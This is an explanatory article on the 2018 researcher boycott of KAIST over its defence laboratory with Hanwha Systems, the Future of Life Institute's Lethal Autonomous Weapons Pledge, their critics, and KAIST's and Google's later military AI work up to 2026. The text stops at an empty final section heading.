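# The 2018 KAIST Boycott and the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge

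## The boycott of KAIST, April 2018

In April 2018, 57 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics declared a boycott of KAIST, a state-run science and technology university in South Korea, because it had opened a laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They ended the boycott within days, after the university's president gave assurances. That July, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched a pledge whose signatories promise not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. A boycott is a refusal to deal with a named target until it meets a stated demand, while a pledge is a public promise about the signatory's own conduct. Both are forms of collective refusal, as are joint refusals by employees to do certain work, and both raise the question of whether such acts create norms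 or only express disapproval. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct that, beyond being a widely held opinion, changes what people do and has consequences for those who violate it.

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on each attack. States have never agreed on a legal definition, but an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a preset description usually counts, while a drone whose remote pilot picks every target does not. Opponents mostly ask for "meaningful human control", which requires a person to keep real judgement over the use of force. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants that control to cover identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and each individual attack. An officer who approves a patrol zone at dawn has exercised some judgement over what a machine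 does there at noon, but how much judgement is enough remains in dispute.

Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in a final report in November 2026, and that treaty negotiations did not start.

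Researchers had lobbied these governments before 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which has gathered more than 34,000 signatures, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It added that most AI researchers have no interest in building such weapons. Two years later, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies signed the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), which implored states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The 2017 letter does not contain the word "ban", though the accompanying press release, UNSW's *Killer robots* (2017), does. Neither letter committed its signatories to refuse work for arms makers.

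### A laboratory and a newspaper report

KAIST and Hanwha Systems opened their Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2018. KAIST put 25 researchers into it, and Hanwha Systems was to send its own people as the subjects required. They planned four projects:

- AI-based systems for command and decisions
- navigation for large unmanned undersea vehicles
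- an AI-based training system for aircraft
- a technique for tracking and recognising objects

In *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, the Korea Times article that set off the affair, Jun reported a Hanwha Systems official as saying that the partners meant to finish all this by the end of the year. Jun began by writing that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms", and then defined AI arms as weapons that would find and eliminate targets without human control. Jun's examples were a missile that detects enemy radar in flight, AI-equipped unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. Jun did not attribute any of these to the new centre, and listed its actual tasks in the next paragraph. Only unmanned submarines appear in both lists, and the centre was to teach them to navigate.

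Readers abroad combined the two paragraphs. Meyer (2018), in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, reported in Fortune that the partners wanted to have software for missiles, submarines and armed quadcopters ready by the end of the year, but the original deadline was for four pieces of software, not armed drones.

But Jun had some grounds for the dramatic framing. In *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, published in the same newspaper on 5 April, Park wrote that the partners had themselves announced in a press release that they were joining the competition over autonomous arms, and that Hanwha Systems' chief executive, Chang Si-kweon, had spoken of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". In its own, milder announcement, quoted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, KAIST said the centre would "contribute to research on national defense incorporating artificial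 intelligence". By early April KAIST had removed this announcement from its website without giving a reason, and the technology magazine New Atlas called the removal curious.

### From private letters to a public threat

The critics first wrote privately. On 5 March Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, and copied in KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul. She asked for clarification about the "weaponization" of the four projects and about reports that the centre would develop fully autonomous weapons. She also reminded the minister that South Korea's delegation had told the CCW in 2015 that it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control". She suggested that the minister explain the matter at the next CCW meeting in April and work towards a national law against such weapons.

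Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney and an organiser of both earlier open letters, also wrote to Shin. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described what followed to Hsu in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*. As far as Russell knew, neither Walsh nor the Campaign received a reply. Walsh waited two weeks, then proposed a boycott and asked colleagues to sign. Russell signed, and also wrote to Steve Kang, a former president of KAIST. Kang apparently knew nothing of the contract, which the university had entered into after his term.

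The signatories dated their letter March 2018 and released it on Wednesday 4 April. The CCW's group of governmental experts was to meet the following Monday. Walsh hoped the boycott would also "add urgency to the discussions at the UN", as Conn (2018) reported in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*.

### The demand

Walsh and colleagues' *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) declared a boycott of "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". For example, the signatories would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or take part in research projects with it.

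To end the boycott, the signatories required only a statement from Shin, KAIST's president. They did not tell him to close the centre, drop Hanwha Systems or give up military research, and they did not ask to see the contract or inspect anything. The qualifier "lacking meaningful human control" narrowed the demand further, since KAIST could meet it and still put AI into weapons, provided that a person stayed in charge of them. Near the end of the letter, the signatories also urged KAIST to work on uses of AI that "improve and not harm human lives". That would rule out much more, but the boycott did not depend on it.

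The posted letter lists 57 signatories from 30 countries, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University. None gives a South Korean affiliation. Press counts vary. Park mentions 50 signatories, most reporters wrote "more than 50", and Walsh's press release at the end of the boycott gives 56, perhaps because it leaves out Walsh himself.

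All the signatories signed as individuals, and the web page with the letter carries a notice that it does not represent the official position of Walsh's university. Some press reports listed Cambridge, Cornell, Berkeley and 52 other institutions as though the universities themselves were about to cut ties. Each signatory could withhold only their own time, invitations and co-authorship. Losing these may still matter a lot to a university, given the signatories' standing, and no one had staked as much on the letters of 2015 and 2017.

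### Shin's reply and the withdrawal

After a month of silence, KAIST answered within hours, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), published on 4 April, already included Shin's statement. The magazine had contacted KAIST for comment, which may have helped prompt the denial. On 5 April, Shin issued his statement to the Korean press, and KAIST emailed its position to the signatories. KAIST said some of them wrote back to thank the university for the clarification, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s KAIST rebuts global boycott*.

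Shin wrote that the news had saddened him. He said that KAIST did not intend to develop "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots", and that the centre's research did "not target individual attacks". He then gave the assurance the signatories had asked for, almost in their own words, that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". His assurance covered the whole university, although the signatories had asked only about the centre.

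The president's description of the centre, which had opened in February, was less complete. He mentioned algorithms for "efficient logistical systems", unmanned navigation and aviation training, and said that KAIST would educate researchers and provide consultation. He left out command systems and object tracking, the two projects closest to the use of force. KAIST did not conceal them, since it told Reuters about all four projects at about the same time. But a signatory who read only the president's summary would have thought the centre's work was further from the use of force than it was.

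Walsh told Reuters that he saw "two significant concessions" in the reply, a renunciation of autonomous weapons and a guarantee of meaningful human control, but that he had to speak with the other signatories before calling off the boycott. He told Times Higher Education that the reply left "some questions unanswered". One was about the unmanned submarine, which may be unable to communicate underwater. Walsh did not see how anybody could then keep meaningful control of it. The problem arises mainly if the submarine is armed, because the last human judgement may then come before the dive, hours or days ahead of any attack.

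The signatories rescinded the boycott on Monday 9 April, the day the governmental experts convened in Geneva. TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* quotes Walsh on KAIST's "swift and clear commitment to the responsible use of artificial intelligence". He and his colleagues would again visit KAIST, host its researchers and work with them. The press release, which Conn reproduces, contains no further comment from him on the submarine. The boycott had lasted five days, including a weekend, so the signatories had had little time to refuse any visits or joint work.

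### What KAIST gave and what it kept

The two concessions Walsh counted were nearly the same. If an autonomous weapon is one that no person meaningfully controls, then promising not to develop such weapons is much the same as promising to keep meaningful control over weapons. Governments had not managed to agree on which weapons count as autonomous, and Shin did not say what he would count as meaningful control or who at KAIST would decide.

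The undertaking also changed as people retold it. Sohn's *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST* reported an assurance that "AI-based weapons would not be developed", which is far broader than anything in Shin's statement. Walsh was more careful, telling New Atlas that KAIST had agreed to ensure meaningful human control "of any AI-based weapon that will be developed". He evidently thought KAIST might develop some.

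KAIST otherwise kept the centre open and the contract in place. On 5 April, the day of Shin's statement to the press, the university told the Korea Times that it would continue cooperating with Hanwha's defence business and researching defence technologies. Park also reported that in March, while Walsh was waiting for an answer, KAIST had signed a memorandum with the South Korean army on advanced combat development systems. Hanwha Systems and KAIST's graduate school of AI later signed a further research agreement, according to Lee in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*.

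The signatories knew this when they called off the boycott. Russell told Hsu that unless KAIST repudiated the contract itself, this was "the best we could hope for". He said many of them thought they would have to monitor KAIST to see whether the president's declaration meant anything. They had no agreed way of doing so. Shin had promised no reports or outside review, and a centre doing defence research for an arms company would be hard to monitor from abroad.

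### Were the four projects weapons?

Walsh told Times Higher Education that, according to advice he had received, four of the centre's projects involved autonomous weapons, one of them a submarine. He did not name his source. He probably meant the four projects on the published list, since the number matches, but as KAIST and Hanwha Systems described them, none was a weapon. One was a training system for aircraft. The undersea project concerned navigation, and neither partner said that the vehicle would be armed.

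Object tracking is hard to judge because it is dual-use research, which serves both civilian and military ends. An algorithm that follows a moving object through a video feed can help find a lost hiker, but autonomous weapons also need one. Command systems are similarly ambiguous, since they may only sort information for an officer or may also recommend targets. Wareham's letter of 5 March handled this ambiguity better than the boycott letter a month later. She asked whether anyone planned to weaponise these systems, while the boycott's signatories, quoting Jun, reported that the centre's goal was to develop autonomous arms.

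On this evidence, the centre was a military AI laboratory that worked on components. Much of the coverage called it an "AI weapons lab", which overstated what anyone had established. The worry still had some basis, because Hanwha Systems sells guided weapons and combat systems, and its chief executive had said that he wanted KAIST's help in supplying his customers. KAIST tried to present the company as an "IT firm" in its press release after the boycott, according to Park, who was not persuaded. Shin's promise does not address this problem, because it covered only KAIST's research. If KAIST delivered a tracking algorithm and Hanwha Systems later built it into a weapon that fires on its own, Shin could fairly say that KAIST had never researched such a weapon.

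A second dispute concerned the partner's record. In the background notes to their letter, the signatories wrote that Hanwha produced cluster munitions and that Norway had therefore excluded it from its pension fund. Over 100 states have signed the convention that prohibits these munitions, but South Korea has not. A Hanwha Systems spokesman denied the charge, saying that the munitions came from Hanwha Corporation, the group's holding company. This is a fair correction to the press release of 9 April and the Reuters report, which both name Hanwha Systems as the manufacturer. It does not refute the notes, which refer to the Hanwha Group, because the spokesman did not deny that the group made the munitions.

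The same press release also describes Hanwha Systems as the maker of a "fully autonomous weapon", the SGR-A1 sentry robot. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) repeats the charge but uses "autonomous" instead of "fully autonomous". The description "fully autonomous" is doubtful. Some sentry guns can track and fire by themselves, but Hsu notes that militaries typically keep a person in the loop to decide whether to shoot.

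### "A bit extreme"

Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Matthew Hutson of the journal Science that it was "a bit extreme" to boycott an entire university over research at a single laboratory. Crowder (2018) repeated the remark in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. His objection has some force. By the signatories' figures, KAIST had 60 professors working in AI alone, and the centre drew on 25 researchers. A boycott of "any part of KAIST" would have mostly affected people who had no say in the contract with Hanwha Systems, including doctoral students in fields far from defence.

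"Maybe Arkin had a point," Crowder wrote, but he thought the UN meetings were likely to accomplish little, and that perhaps only extreme actions had a chance of slowing the development of killer robots. This defence is weak because stalled diplomacy is not evidence that a boycott works, nor does it help the students.

Walsh came closest to answering Arkin on 9 April, in comments to New Atlas that did not mention him. He said that he and others had privately sought assurances from KAIST more than a month earlier, and that KAIST gave them "very publicly and very clearly" the day after they announced the boycott. They had therefore tried the milder course first, and it had failed. This is a better argument than Crowder's, but it compares only a private letter with a boycott of all of KAIST. Walsh could also have published his unanswered questions or threatened to boycott the centre alone.

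A boycott of the centre alone, however, would probably have had little effect, because few of the signatories can have had any dealings with a weeks-old defence laboratory. They could withhold contact with the rest of KAIST, and the president of the whole university was the person who could give the assurance. Arkin disliked the boycott's breadth, but that breadth also made the threat serious. It is less clear whether a threat was needed, since the president was ready to answer within hours and might have responded to an open question from 57 well-known researchers.

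Russell admitted to Hsu that he normally has "misgivings" about boycotts. He thought this one appropriate because AI researchers had already shown broad public agreement against lethal autonomous weapons, so the signatories were holding KAIST to a position that much of their field shared. This argument addresses whether they had the standing to act, but not Arkin's complaint about the bystanders. The boycott was withdrawn too quickly to show how much it would have harmed those bystanders.

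## The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, July 2018

Three months after the boycott of KAIST ended, Walsh, Russell, Bengio and many others signed a pledge about their own conduct. Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, announced it on 18 July 2018 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Stockholm. Walsh was another of the main organisers. By then over 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed, according to the press release, Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). The Future of Life Institute's web page for the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is dated 6 June, so the organisers had probably spent some weeks collecting names.

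By the end of July the institute counted over 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals as signatories. In August 2026 the page showed 5,218 signatures, so about half of all signatories had joined before the launch. The total is less than a sixth of what the 2015 open letter gathered, perhaps because the pledge's signatories commit themselves to something, or only because it was the third such appeal in three years.

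### Who signed

The organisations that signed the pledge include Google DeepMind, University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation and the robot maker Clearpath Robotics. Individual signatories include DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research. Elon Musk, who sat on the Future of Life Institute's board (Fortune, 2018), also signed, as did Dae-Shik Kim, a professor of electrical engineering at KAIST.

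The Future of Life Institute's list of organisations includes DeepMind but not Google, although many Google engineers signed as individuals. Musk signed, but neither Tesla nor SpaceX did. Cheryl Chumley complained in The Washington Times (2018) that Chinese companies were not joining. In *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), a podcast the institute published two weeks after the launch, Walsh said that colleagues in China had told him privately that they sympathised, but that speaking publicly could end their careers. At least one researcher from a large Chinese company did sign, Jeff Cao of the Tencent Research Institute.

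Anyone can add a name through a form on the page, and the organisers do not seem to have checked the entries closely. The list of organisations includes "founder" and "Journal", and two companies appear twice, so the totals are approximate. But the pledge's standing depends much more on its well-known signatories than on the exact count.

### Two reasons and a promise

The pledge has fewer than 300 words. It starts from the principle that the decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine", and gives a moral and a pragmatic reason for it.

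The pledge's moral argument is that machines should not make "life-taking decisions for which others – or nobody – will be culpable". If a machine picks its own victims, a court may blame a commander for a death he did not choose, or may find nobody to blame. This argument would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Walsh made a separate argument in the press release, that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and who dies. That argument would weaken if machines' judgement improved. He seems aware of this, because he said in the podcast that he worried about incompetent machines over the next ten years and, after that, about competent ones, which would change the speed and accuracy of war.

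The pragmatic reason is that these weapons would destabilise every country by removing the "risk, attributability, and difficulty of taking human lives". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a member of the institute, explained in Gizmodo's *Thousands of Top AI Experts Vow to Never Build Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the weapons need little manpower and their use is hard to trace, so the military powers that develop them may end up empowering "non-state actors and fringe groups". Walsh added that a country that shot one down and opened it up would not learn who had launched it, and would have no radio signal to trace to a base. He had recently told South Koreans that such weapons would make their country less safe, because North Korea could obtain them more easily than nuclear ones.

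The signatories also fear that a single group could set off an arms race that the world lacks the means to manage. In this respect, they consider autonomous weapons "quite different from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons". Tegmark, however, called autonomous weapons "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons" in the press release and wanted the world to deal with both in the same way. Both claims can be true, but a similar treaty may achieve less if autonomous weapons are harder to control than biological ones.

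The pledge then calls on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against these weapons. The word "ban" appears only in a note underneath about the 30 countries that had endorsed one. Because such laws do not yet exist, the signatories promise that they will "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. This wording makes the promise look like a stopgap, and Conn described it in the podcast as something to do "in the meantime". It is unclear whether a weak treaty that allowed some of these weapons would release the signatories from their promise.

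The promise covers more activities than Shin's April assurance, since he spoke only of KAIST's research and development. Its broadest word, "support", could plausibly include investment, and at least one investment firm, Vy Capital, signed.

### What the text leaves open

The pledge defines its subject only in passing, as weapons "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". The Verge's report on the launch, which MacSurfer (2018) carried in full, gives the example of a gun turret that chooses its targets while a person approves every shot without looking. Because the person does intervene, the turret seems to fall outside the pledge. Shin's assurance ruled out weapons "lacking meaningful human control", which would probably include the turret, so on this point KAIST had promised more under threat of a boycott than the signatories did voluntarily in Stockholm. Richard Moyes,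 whose organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" and signed the pledge, said in the podcast that a person who presses a button because a screen says so does not really exercise control.

In the press release, Conn defined a lethal autonomous weapon more precisely, as one that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. Conn excluded today's drones, which people control, and systems that "merely defend against other weapons". The pledge that people signed has neither exclusion. According to Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), the missile defence systems Aegis and Patriot count as lethal autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition when they run in "auto-fire" mode. They don't count under Conn's definition as long as they shoot at missiles.

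The Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them on its own, is harder to classify. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, explained in the podcast that it looks for radar signals, not people, though anyone standing next to the radar will probably die. It fits the pledge's phrase about selecting and engaging targets, but it fits Conn's definition only if killing the radar's crew counts as targeting them. In a guide for diplomats, the Future of Life Institute (2024) later adopted a broader definition that does not mention killing, describing autonomous weapons as systems that "select and apply force to targets without human control".

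A better definition would still have left a question of degree. Scharre compared a missile that searches one square kilometre for a minute with one that searches a thousand for eight hours. The person who fires the first missile still controls what it hits. Scharre did not know where to draw the line between the two, even though he had tried to write such guidance for weapons developers when he worked at the Pentagon.

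The pledge also has no rule for dual-use research and no procedure for checking whether signatories comply. They do not have to report anything, and there is no penalty for breaking the pledge, not even removal from the list.

The pledge also does not explain what an organisation commits to by signing. DeepMind belonged to the same corporate group as Google, and a subsidiary cannot ordinarily bind its parent. If Google took DeepMind's research and built a weapon with it, DeepMind might have broken its promise, or it might simply have had no power to stop Google. It is similarly unclear whether University College London's signature covers its staff. The pledge does not require the university to change its contracts or research rules, so a professor there who never signed could reasonably doubt that it applies to her. Individual signatures are simpler. Musk's should cover what he decides as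 head of SpaceX, since a chief executive who orders a weapon takes part in developing it, but it would not bind his successor.

### Three invented cases

Suppose an academic who signed the pledge publishes the code for an object tracker, and an arms firm she has never dealt with uses it in a drone that finds and shoots people by itself. She has probably kept her promise. She did not participate in developing the drone in any ordinary sense, and she "supported" it only if a person can support something without knowing about it. If the pledge covered unknowing support, it would forbid a large part of computer vision, which the organisers cannot have wanted. Walsh, who is keen to have self-driving cars, said in the podcast that "pretty much the same algorithms" let a car avoid pedestrians and let a drone hunt combatants. The academic would clearly break her promise if she helped the firm adapt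 her tracker for that drone. The pledge does not address the cases in between, such as taking the firm's money for general work on tracking while suspecting what it is for.

Two computer scientists, Christoffer Heckman and Rafael Frongillo, raised much the same problem in University of Colorado Boulder's *CU engineering faculty respond to lethal autonomous weapons pledge*. They imagined a camera drone that recognises a subject chosen by its user and flies into position to photograph it. Someone could make it trigger other hardware instead of the camera without changing the software, and Heckman and Frongillo asked whether the drone's makers had then been developing a weapon unwittingly. A later investigation of 13 British universities suggests how common such cases may be. According to Scientists for Global Responsibility (2023), which signed the pledge, campaigners against autonomous weapons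 found 65 research programmes at risk of contributing to such weapons, directly or indirectly, and rated 17 as high risk. These are the campaigners' judgements and do not show that any of the research was used in a weapon.

An engineer might build the navigation for an unmanned submarine, as KAIST planned to do. If the vessel only surveys the seabed, the pledge does not apply. If she knows that it will carry torpedoes and select crewed ships to sink without human approval, the pledge most likely does apply, even if she never works on the targeting software. The weapon needs navigation to reach its targets, so she is helping to develop it.

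Her position is less clear if the submarine attacks only mines or other unmanned vessels. Conn's exclusion for defence against other weapons may cover this, but the pledge itself does not include it. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the institute and other groups as seeking to ban weapons aimed at people but differing on machines that fight machines. The vessel's purpose may also change. Walsh described an autonomous ship that the US Navy had launched to hunt mines and submarines, and said there was now talk of arming it. If that happened to the engineer's submarine, she would presumably have to stop work on it. The pledge does not specify whether she would also have to object or try to get her earlier work back.

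Finally, suppose a company sells a general AI model to a defence ministry. If the ministry uses it to translate documents or plan deliveries, the company has kept the pledge, which does not rule out military customers. If the contract is for software that will let drones choose and kill people on their own, the company has broken it. But a general model has no single purpose, and the ministry may connect it to a weapon years later on a network the company cannot see. The company could then honestly say that it sold a model and not a weapon. The pledge does not require it to ask how the model will be used, restrict uses in the contract or cut off a customer.

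Lucid, an AI company that signed the pledge, went further. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) records its promise that it "will not allow use of any AI technology it creates for weaponry". This covers customers' use of the technology and every kind of weapon. The promise gave Lucid a reason to find out what its customers were doing, though it would still have needed a way to do so.

### Criticism at the launch

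Scharre told The Verge that the pledge was unlikely to affect international policy. He said that most governments already agreed with its main promise, and that at least 30 nations had human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend against rockets and missiles. He thought the real debate was about "the middle space", where he found the press release "somewhat ambiguous". He presumably meant weapons such as the Harpy, which go out and attack but do not look for individual people. He was less dismissive to CNN (2018), saying that the pledge "may have some impact" on the UN meetings that August. He may have expected diplomats to discuss it without changing their positions.

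His objection about the middle space seems right to the extent that the pledge is clearest about weapons that few governments openly defended. But the promise is not empty, because governments that say they don't want a weapon today may want it later, and would then need engineers to build it.

Scharre also found "sustained engagement from AI researchers" lacking in explaining their concerns to policymakers. This is a little unfair to Walsh, who had been at the UN meeting in April. At the end of July the institute also hosted Scharre and five other experts on a long podcast, where they discussed definitions in far more detail than the pledge does. Scharre argued there that bans hold best when everyone knows exactly what they forbid. He said the European powers refrained from using poison gas against each other in the Second World War, but their restraint over bombing cities collapsed after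 a German bomber strayed off course and hit London.

Kelsey Atherton pressed the same point in C4ISRNET's *AI companies pledge to not develop deadly autonomous weapons* (2018). He asked whether signatories would design sensors that a third party later built into a weapon, and whether the pledge allowed systems that intercept rockets. Conn had addressed interceptors in the press release, but not sensors. Atherton conceded that it was perhaps too much to expect a definition from the signatories before international law had one. But he feared that without one, the pledge could be abandoned when it became inconvenient, as nations had abandoned the Washington Naval Treaty, a 1920s agreement to limit warships.

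Other critics wanted something broader or tougher. A week after the launch, Futurism's *Leaders Who Pledged Not To Build Autonomous Killing Machines Are Ignoring The Real Problem* objected that the pledge did not cover cyberattacks, and noted that the US Department of Defense had not signed. The objection about cyberattacks is weak, because a promise about one kind of weapon need not cover all of them. Chumley called the pledge "a bit naive", since hostile governments would build the weapons anyway and "a simple agreement among gentlemen holds little meaning among thieves". The signatories would partly agree, which is why they also asked for laws. Heckman and Frongillo doubted that laws would be easy to enforce, because the weapons are built from code and inspectors would have no obvious site to visit. They welcomed the pledge but wanted researchers to help plan regulation.

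Pentagon spokesperson Michelle Baldanza said that AI could help to deter war and reduce civilian casualties, and that the pledge showed the need for "robust dialogue" with researchers, according to *Leading AI researchers vow to not develop autonomous weapons* (McFarland, 2018). Walsh agreed in part. In the podcast, he called clearing minefields "a perfect job for a robot" and said that AI could help soldiers to tell combatants from civilians, but he objected to removing people from the decision to kill. He also thought that regulation would protect the rest of the field, because bans on chemical weapons had not held back chemistry, while public revulsion against AI in war might hold back AI.

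Tegmark made the largest claim for the pledge, saying that AI leaders were "shifting from talk to action" and "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect". The pledge did go further than the letters of 2015 and 2017, but a policy normally includes some means of carrying it out, and the organisers had left that to each signatory.

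## What KAIST, the signatories and governments did afterwards, 2018 to 2026

Jun reported in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (2018) that, two months after the boycott, KAIST had an ethics subcommittee within its AI institute. Jun said its job was to study ethical questions and mentioned no power over research contracts. KAIST also invited Walsh to a public forum on 21 June to speak about the arguments for and against autonomous weapons. UnBias (2018), a British research project on bias in algorithms, lists him among the speakers and notes that Korean journalists came to follow up the boycott.

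By November 2020 KAIST had also written its own ethics standard for AI. Park Eun-jee's *Bureaucracy weighs in on AI, gives it a to-do list* mentioned the standard but did not describe it, so it is unclear whether the standard applies to military research, or whether the subcommittee looked at the defence projects that followed.

### KAIST's defence work

There were many such projects. Shin had promised that KAIST would not research autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, which left it free to do most other military work.

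In August 2020 Hanwha Systems signed a three-year agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI. Ki-min Lee reported that the partners planned to choose research projects together and test the company's AI platform, HAiQV, and that the company would favour the school's students for internships and jobs. The agreement covers general AI research and recruitment, so it counts as permitted work. Still, the company at the centre of the boycott became a closer partner of the university within about two years.

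KAIST also has a research institute for security and defence. Its website lists 2021 agreements with the South Korean air force and with Hanwha, the latter for a space research centre. The institute's space systems group works on tracking objects, as the 2018 laboratory did, though these objects may well be satellites or debris. An agreement to do space research does not break the assurance, but the website's description is too short to show how anyone will use the tracking.

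In December 2022 a KAIST team secured 12.95 billion won to set up a drone research institute, and it has been developing tiny drones and shape-changing ones that can land on rough ground, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Begins Development of Military Ultra-Small Nano and Transformable Drones*. The defence ministry is a partner and the drones are for military use. That could mean scouting or attack, so an outsider cannot judge whether the project is compatible with the assurance.

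In May 2023 the army moved its Research Center for Future & Innovation onto the KAIST campus. An army official told Hae-Sung Lee, in *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (2023), that the army had never before put one of its organisations inside a civilian university or research institute. The army copied the idea from the US Army Futures Command, which has a base at the University of Texas. With the move, the centre grew from two divisions to five, including one for manned and unmanned systems and one for AI and cyber operations. Hosting the centre does not break the assurance, because Shin spoke only about KAIST's own research and the centre belongs to the army. The assurance would cover any work KAIST's professors do on the centre's unmanned systems, but the division names do not show what work, if any, they do.

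Two months later Hanwha Aerospace, another company in the Hanwha group, opened its "Autonomy Hub" at KAIST. The researchers there were to help unmanned military vehicles find their way across rough country without prior information about it. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* lists three tasks, to run until the first half of 2026:

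- recognising the surroundings in rugged terrain
- planning routes that take the terrain into account
- estimating the vehicle's position when an enemy jams its radio signals

Hanwha Aerospace had already built an unmanned vehicle, the Arion-SMET, and was using it to collect driving data, according to Kim (2023) in *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs*. In July 2026 South Korea's defence procurement agency chose the company to produce the vehicle for logistics, reconnaissance and evacuating casualties (OECD, *South Korea Selects Hanwha Aerospace for Military AI Unmanned Ground Vehicle Project*, 2026). Nobody has shown that the production model will use KAIST's software, though that would be an obvious use for it. Navigation for a vehicle with those three jobs is permitted defence work. As with the unmanned submarine of 2018, that could change if someone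 arms the vehicle and lets it choose its own targets.

The swarm research comes closest to what the boycotters feared. KAIST runs a Defense Intelligent Swarm Systems Research Center with the participation of the missile maker LIG Nex1. Their joint projects cover swarm-control software, combat that combines manned and unmanned systems, and uses in surveillance, reconnaissance and interception. In July 2025 the two agreed to open a second centre, for autonomous defence systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate*. Lee Kwang-hyung, KAIST's president at the time, said that intelligent swarms would achieve "combat efficiency and cost reduction". LIG Nex1's chief executive hoped to combine his company's missiles and unmanned systems with KAIST's AI and "revolutionize the future battlefield".

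Public information is not enough to judge whether this breaks the assurance. Interception may only mean stopping incoming drones or missiles. "Manned-unmanned" combat involves a person, who could be approving each attack or merely flying alongside. Neither executive mentioned human control in his published remarks, though Shin had made it the centre of his promise seven years earlier.

Two further ventures involve KAIST less directly. In one, Korea Aerospace Industries, Hanwha Systems and the AI company Funzin set up a centre for AI in electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving an enemy's electronics. Chen's *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center* reports that the centre is in Korea Aerospace Industries' own facility within KAIST and that KAIST's leaders attended the opening. Jamming a radar does not select people to kill, so this work looks permitted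 even if KAIST's researchers take part.

In 2026 KAIST's Mobility AX Research Center also became a partner in a planned South Korean hub for AI defence robots, with a 45,190-square-metre testing and certification site, according to Defence Blog's *South Korea builds AI defense robot hub*. Testing robots does not in itself break the assurance either, but it would matter which robots KAIST helped bring into service, and that is not yet clear.

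No public evidence shows that KAIST has broken its word, but it isn't certain that KAIST has kept it, mainly because of the swarm projects.

### Google and Project Maven

Google never signed the pledge, but its employees had protested against its work on Project Maven before the pledge appeared. In that project the Pentagon, with Google as its partner, used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones as part of the process of choosing targets. In 2018 almost 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

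The Pentagon continued Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google's contract had been worth a few million dollars. The Next Web puts Palantir's investment in Maven since then at $13 billion.

In June 2018, a month before the pledge, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Its promise on weapons was broader than the pledge, which covers only autonomous weapons. But because Google had made the promise on its own, it could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement. In February 2025 it removed the passage from its website, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

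Google's military business had started to grow well before that. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service for its staff that runs on Google's Gemini model, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce of three million. The agents ran on unclassified systems, and much of what they did may have been office work, which the pledge would have allowed if Google had signed it.

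### The drone swarm contest

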